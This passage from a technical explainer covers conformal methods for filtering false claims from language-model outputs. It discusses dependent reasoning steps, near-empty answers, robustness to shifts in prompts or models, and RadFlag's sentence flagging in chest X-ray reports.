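Kuwahara and colleagues consider it too rigid to count a whole answer as a failure for one false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove a weaker guarantee, which requires only a set fraction of the retained claims to be true, but they found that it helped little in practice.

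### Claims that depend on earlier ones

Filtering each claim separately can remove one that a later claim relies on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model calculates the slope of a line in two ways and sets the results equal. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted the second calculation but kept the step that uses it. Every remaining step was true, but a reader could no longer follow the argument.

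Rubin-Toles and colleagues have GPT-4o draw a graph of which steps depend on which. When the filter removes a step, it also removes the steps that depend on it. They apply the conformal procedure to these connected sets of steps, so the guarantee covers both whether the steps are true and whether earlier steps support them. A step's score combines how often it appears in five repeated answers with the scores of the steps that depend on it.

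On competition mathematics, 90% of the filtered solutions met this stricter standard, and the filter kept close to 80% of the steps. The older method missed its target under the same standard.

They also gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. Before filtering, 28% of its solutions contained errors. The table shows the share with errors after this second attempt.

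| Error target for the filter | Steps filtered separately | Steps filtered with their dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% | 11% |
| 15% | 19% | 14% |

The approach did not suit biographies. The graphs the researchers generated for them made no sense and contained circular dependencies, since facts about a person's life rarely follow from one another in a fixed order. Some biographical claims do depend on others, though. For example, "She sold the company in 1975" is hard to understand without the claim that she founded it. Rewriting claims so that each makes sense alone avoids part of this problem.

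### Near-empty answers

An empty answer counts as free of false claims, so a filter can meet its target by deleting nearly everything. Suppose a filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 20 of the other 40 still contain a false claim. The filter has met a target of 80% of answers free of false claims, but half of the answers that still have any content contain one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also report how many answers keep at least one claim and how many of those are free of errors. They also measure whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question. They tested models that received a reference text with each question, and most of their scores compared claims with that text rather than with repeated answers. Even with this help, strict targets left few true claims and many empty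 answers. The losses could well be larger for support scores, which are computed without a reference text.

The problem is milder in mathematics. With an error target of 10%, only 64% of the error-free solutions from Rubin-Toles and colleagues contained the correct final answer. They describe Cherian and colleagues' method as a partial solution, because it can weaken the guarantee for some prompts to keep more of the answer.

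### When the prompts or the model change

The guarantee fails if new answers differ systematically from the labelled ones. This can happen when users phrase their questions differently, or when a developer changes the model or the program that splits the text into claims.

Chen and colleagues tested such a change by setting the threshold with Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled claims from GPT-4, then filtering answers by Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially for strict targets and on mathematics. Filtering with some entailment scores still met the target, but only by removing many more true claims, and these scores gave different results with two other small models.

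In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as the proportion of false claims rose. Adding enough false claims to the labelled sample brought the share back up to the target but left many more answers empty. The scores could not separate the planted claims from the true ones, so removing them required a higher threshold for all claims.

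A system can also refuse prompts that differ too much from its labelled sample. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) does this for a different task, translating instructions into formal logic. It turns each instruction into an embedding, measures the average distance to the most similar reference instructions, and defers instructions that are unusually far away. The user can limit how often it defers ordinary instructions by mistake. But no such check can detect every change, and one based only on prompts would not detect a new version of the model. Developers should therefore label a fresh sample of answers whenever they change the model.

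### Flagging sentences in radiology reports

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) used repeated answers to check chest X-ray reports written by two vision language models. For each X-ray, each model wrote one report at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one. GPT-4 then counted how many of the ten supported each sentence of the first report.

The instructions to GPT-4 use radiology conventions to interpret omissions. Radiologists often leave out normal findings, so a sentence such as "the lungs are clear" counts as supported unless another report contradicts it. But they usually list every abnormality, so an abnormal finding counts as unsupported if the other report doesn't mention it. A finding still counts as supported if the other report gives a slightly different size or severity.

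The researchers used conformal risk control to set the threshold on 300 reports and tested it on 208 others, using the radiologists' original reports as the reference. Conformal risk control is related to Mohri and Hashimoto's method, but here it limits false alarms instead of missed errors. The percentages in the table are based on the published counts.

| Model | Flags a sentence if supported by | Flagged sentences that were false | False sentences flagged | True sentences flagged |
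|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | Fewer than 6 of 10 | 73% | 28% | 6% |
| MedVersa | Fewer than 4 of 10 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| RaDialog | Fewer than 4 of 10 | 71% | 24% | 9% |
| RaDialog | Fewer than 2 of 10 | 78% | 13% | 3% |

For each model, the higher threshold corresponds to a 5% limit on false alarms and the lower one to a 2% limit. Both limits apply to the number of true sentences flagged as a share of all sentences, not just the true ones. For RaDialog, the higher threshold flagged 61 true sentences out of 1,355 total, or 4.5%, which is within the limit even though it is 9% of the true sentences.

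Most flags were correct, but even the higher thresholds missed about three-quarters of the false sentences. Deleting the flagged sentences would therefore improve the reports only slightly, reducing the share of false sentences from 37% to 31% for MedVersa. When the researchers tried automatic deletion, it had little effect on standard measures of report quality.

The results also varied by type of finding. Among MedVersa's sentences about medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the method flagged 54 false and 9 true ones. Among those about the lungs, it flagged 24 false and 15 true ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each category.

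GPT-4 both scored the sentences and labelled them true or false, which may inflate the results. Its labels agreed with clinicians' labels on 84% of 547 sentences. The test also used archived X-rays, so it doesn't measure whether the flags help radiologists at work.

The number of flags was also useful for deciding which reports to withhold. The researchers withheld the 57 of 208 MedVersa reports that had at least two flagged sentences. These averaged 4.2 false sentences, compared with 1.9 in the accepted reports. The difference was smaller for RaDialog, at 3.6 against 2.7. The accepted reports from both models still averaged about two or three false sentences each, so a radiologist would have to check them too.
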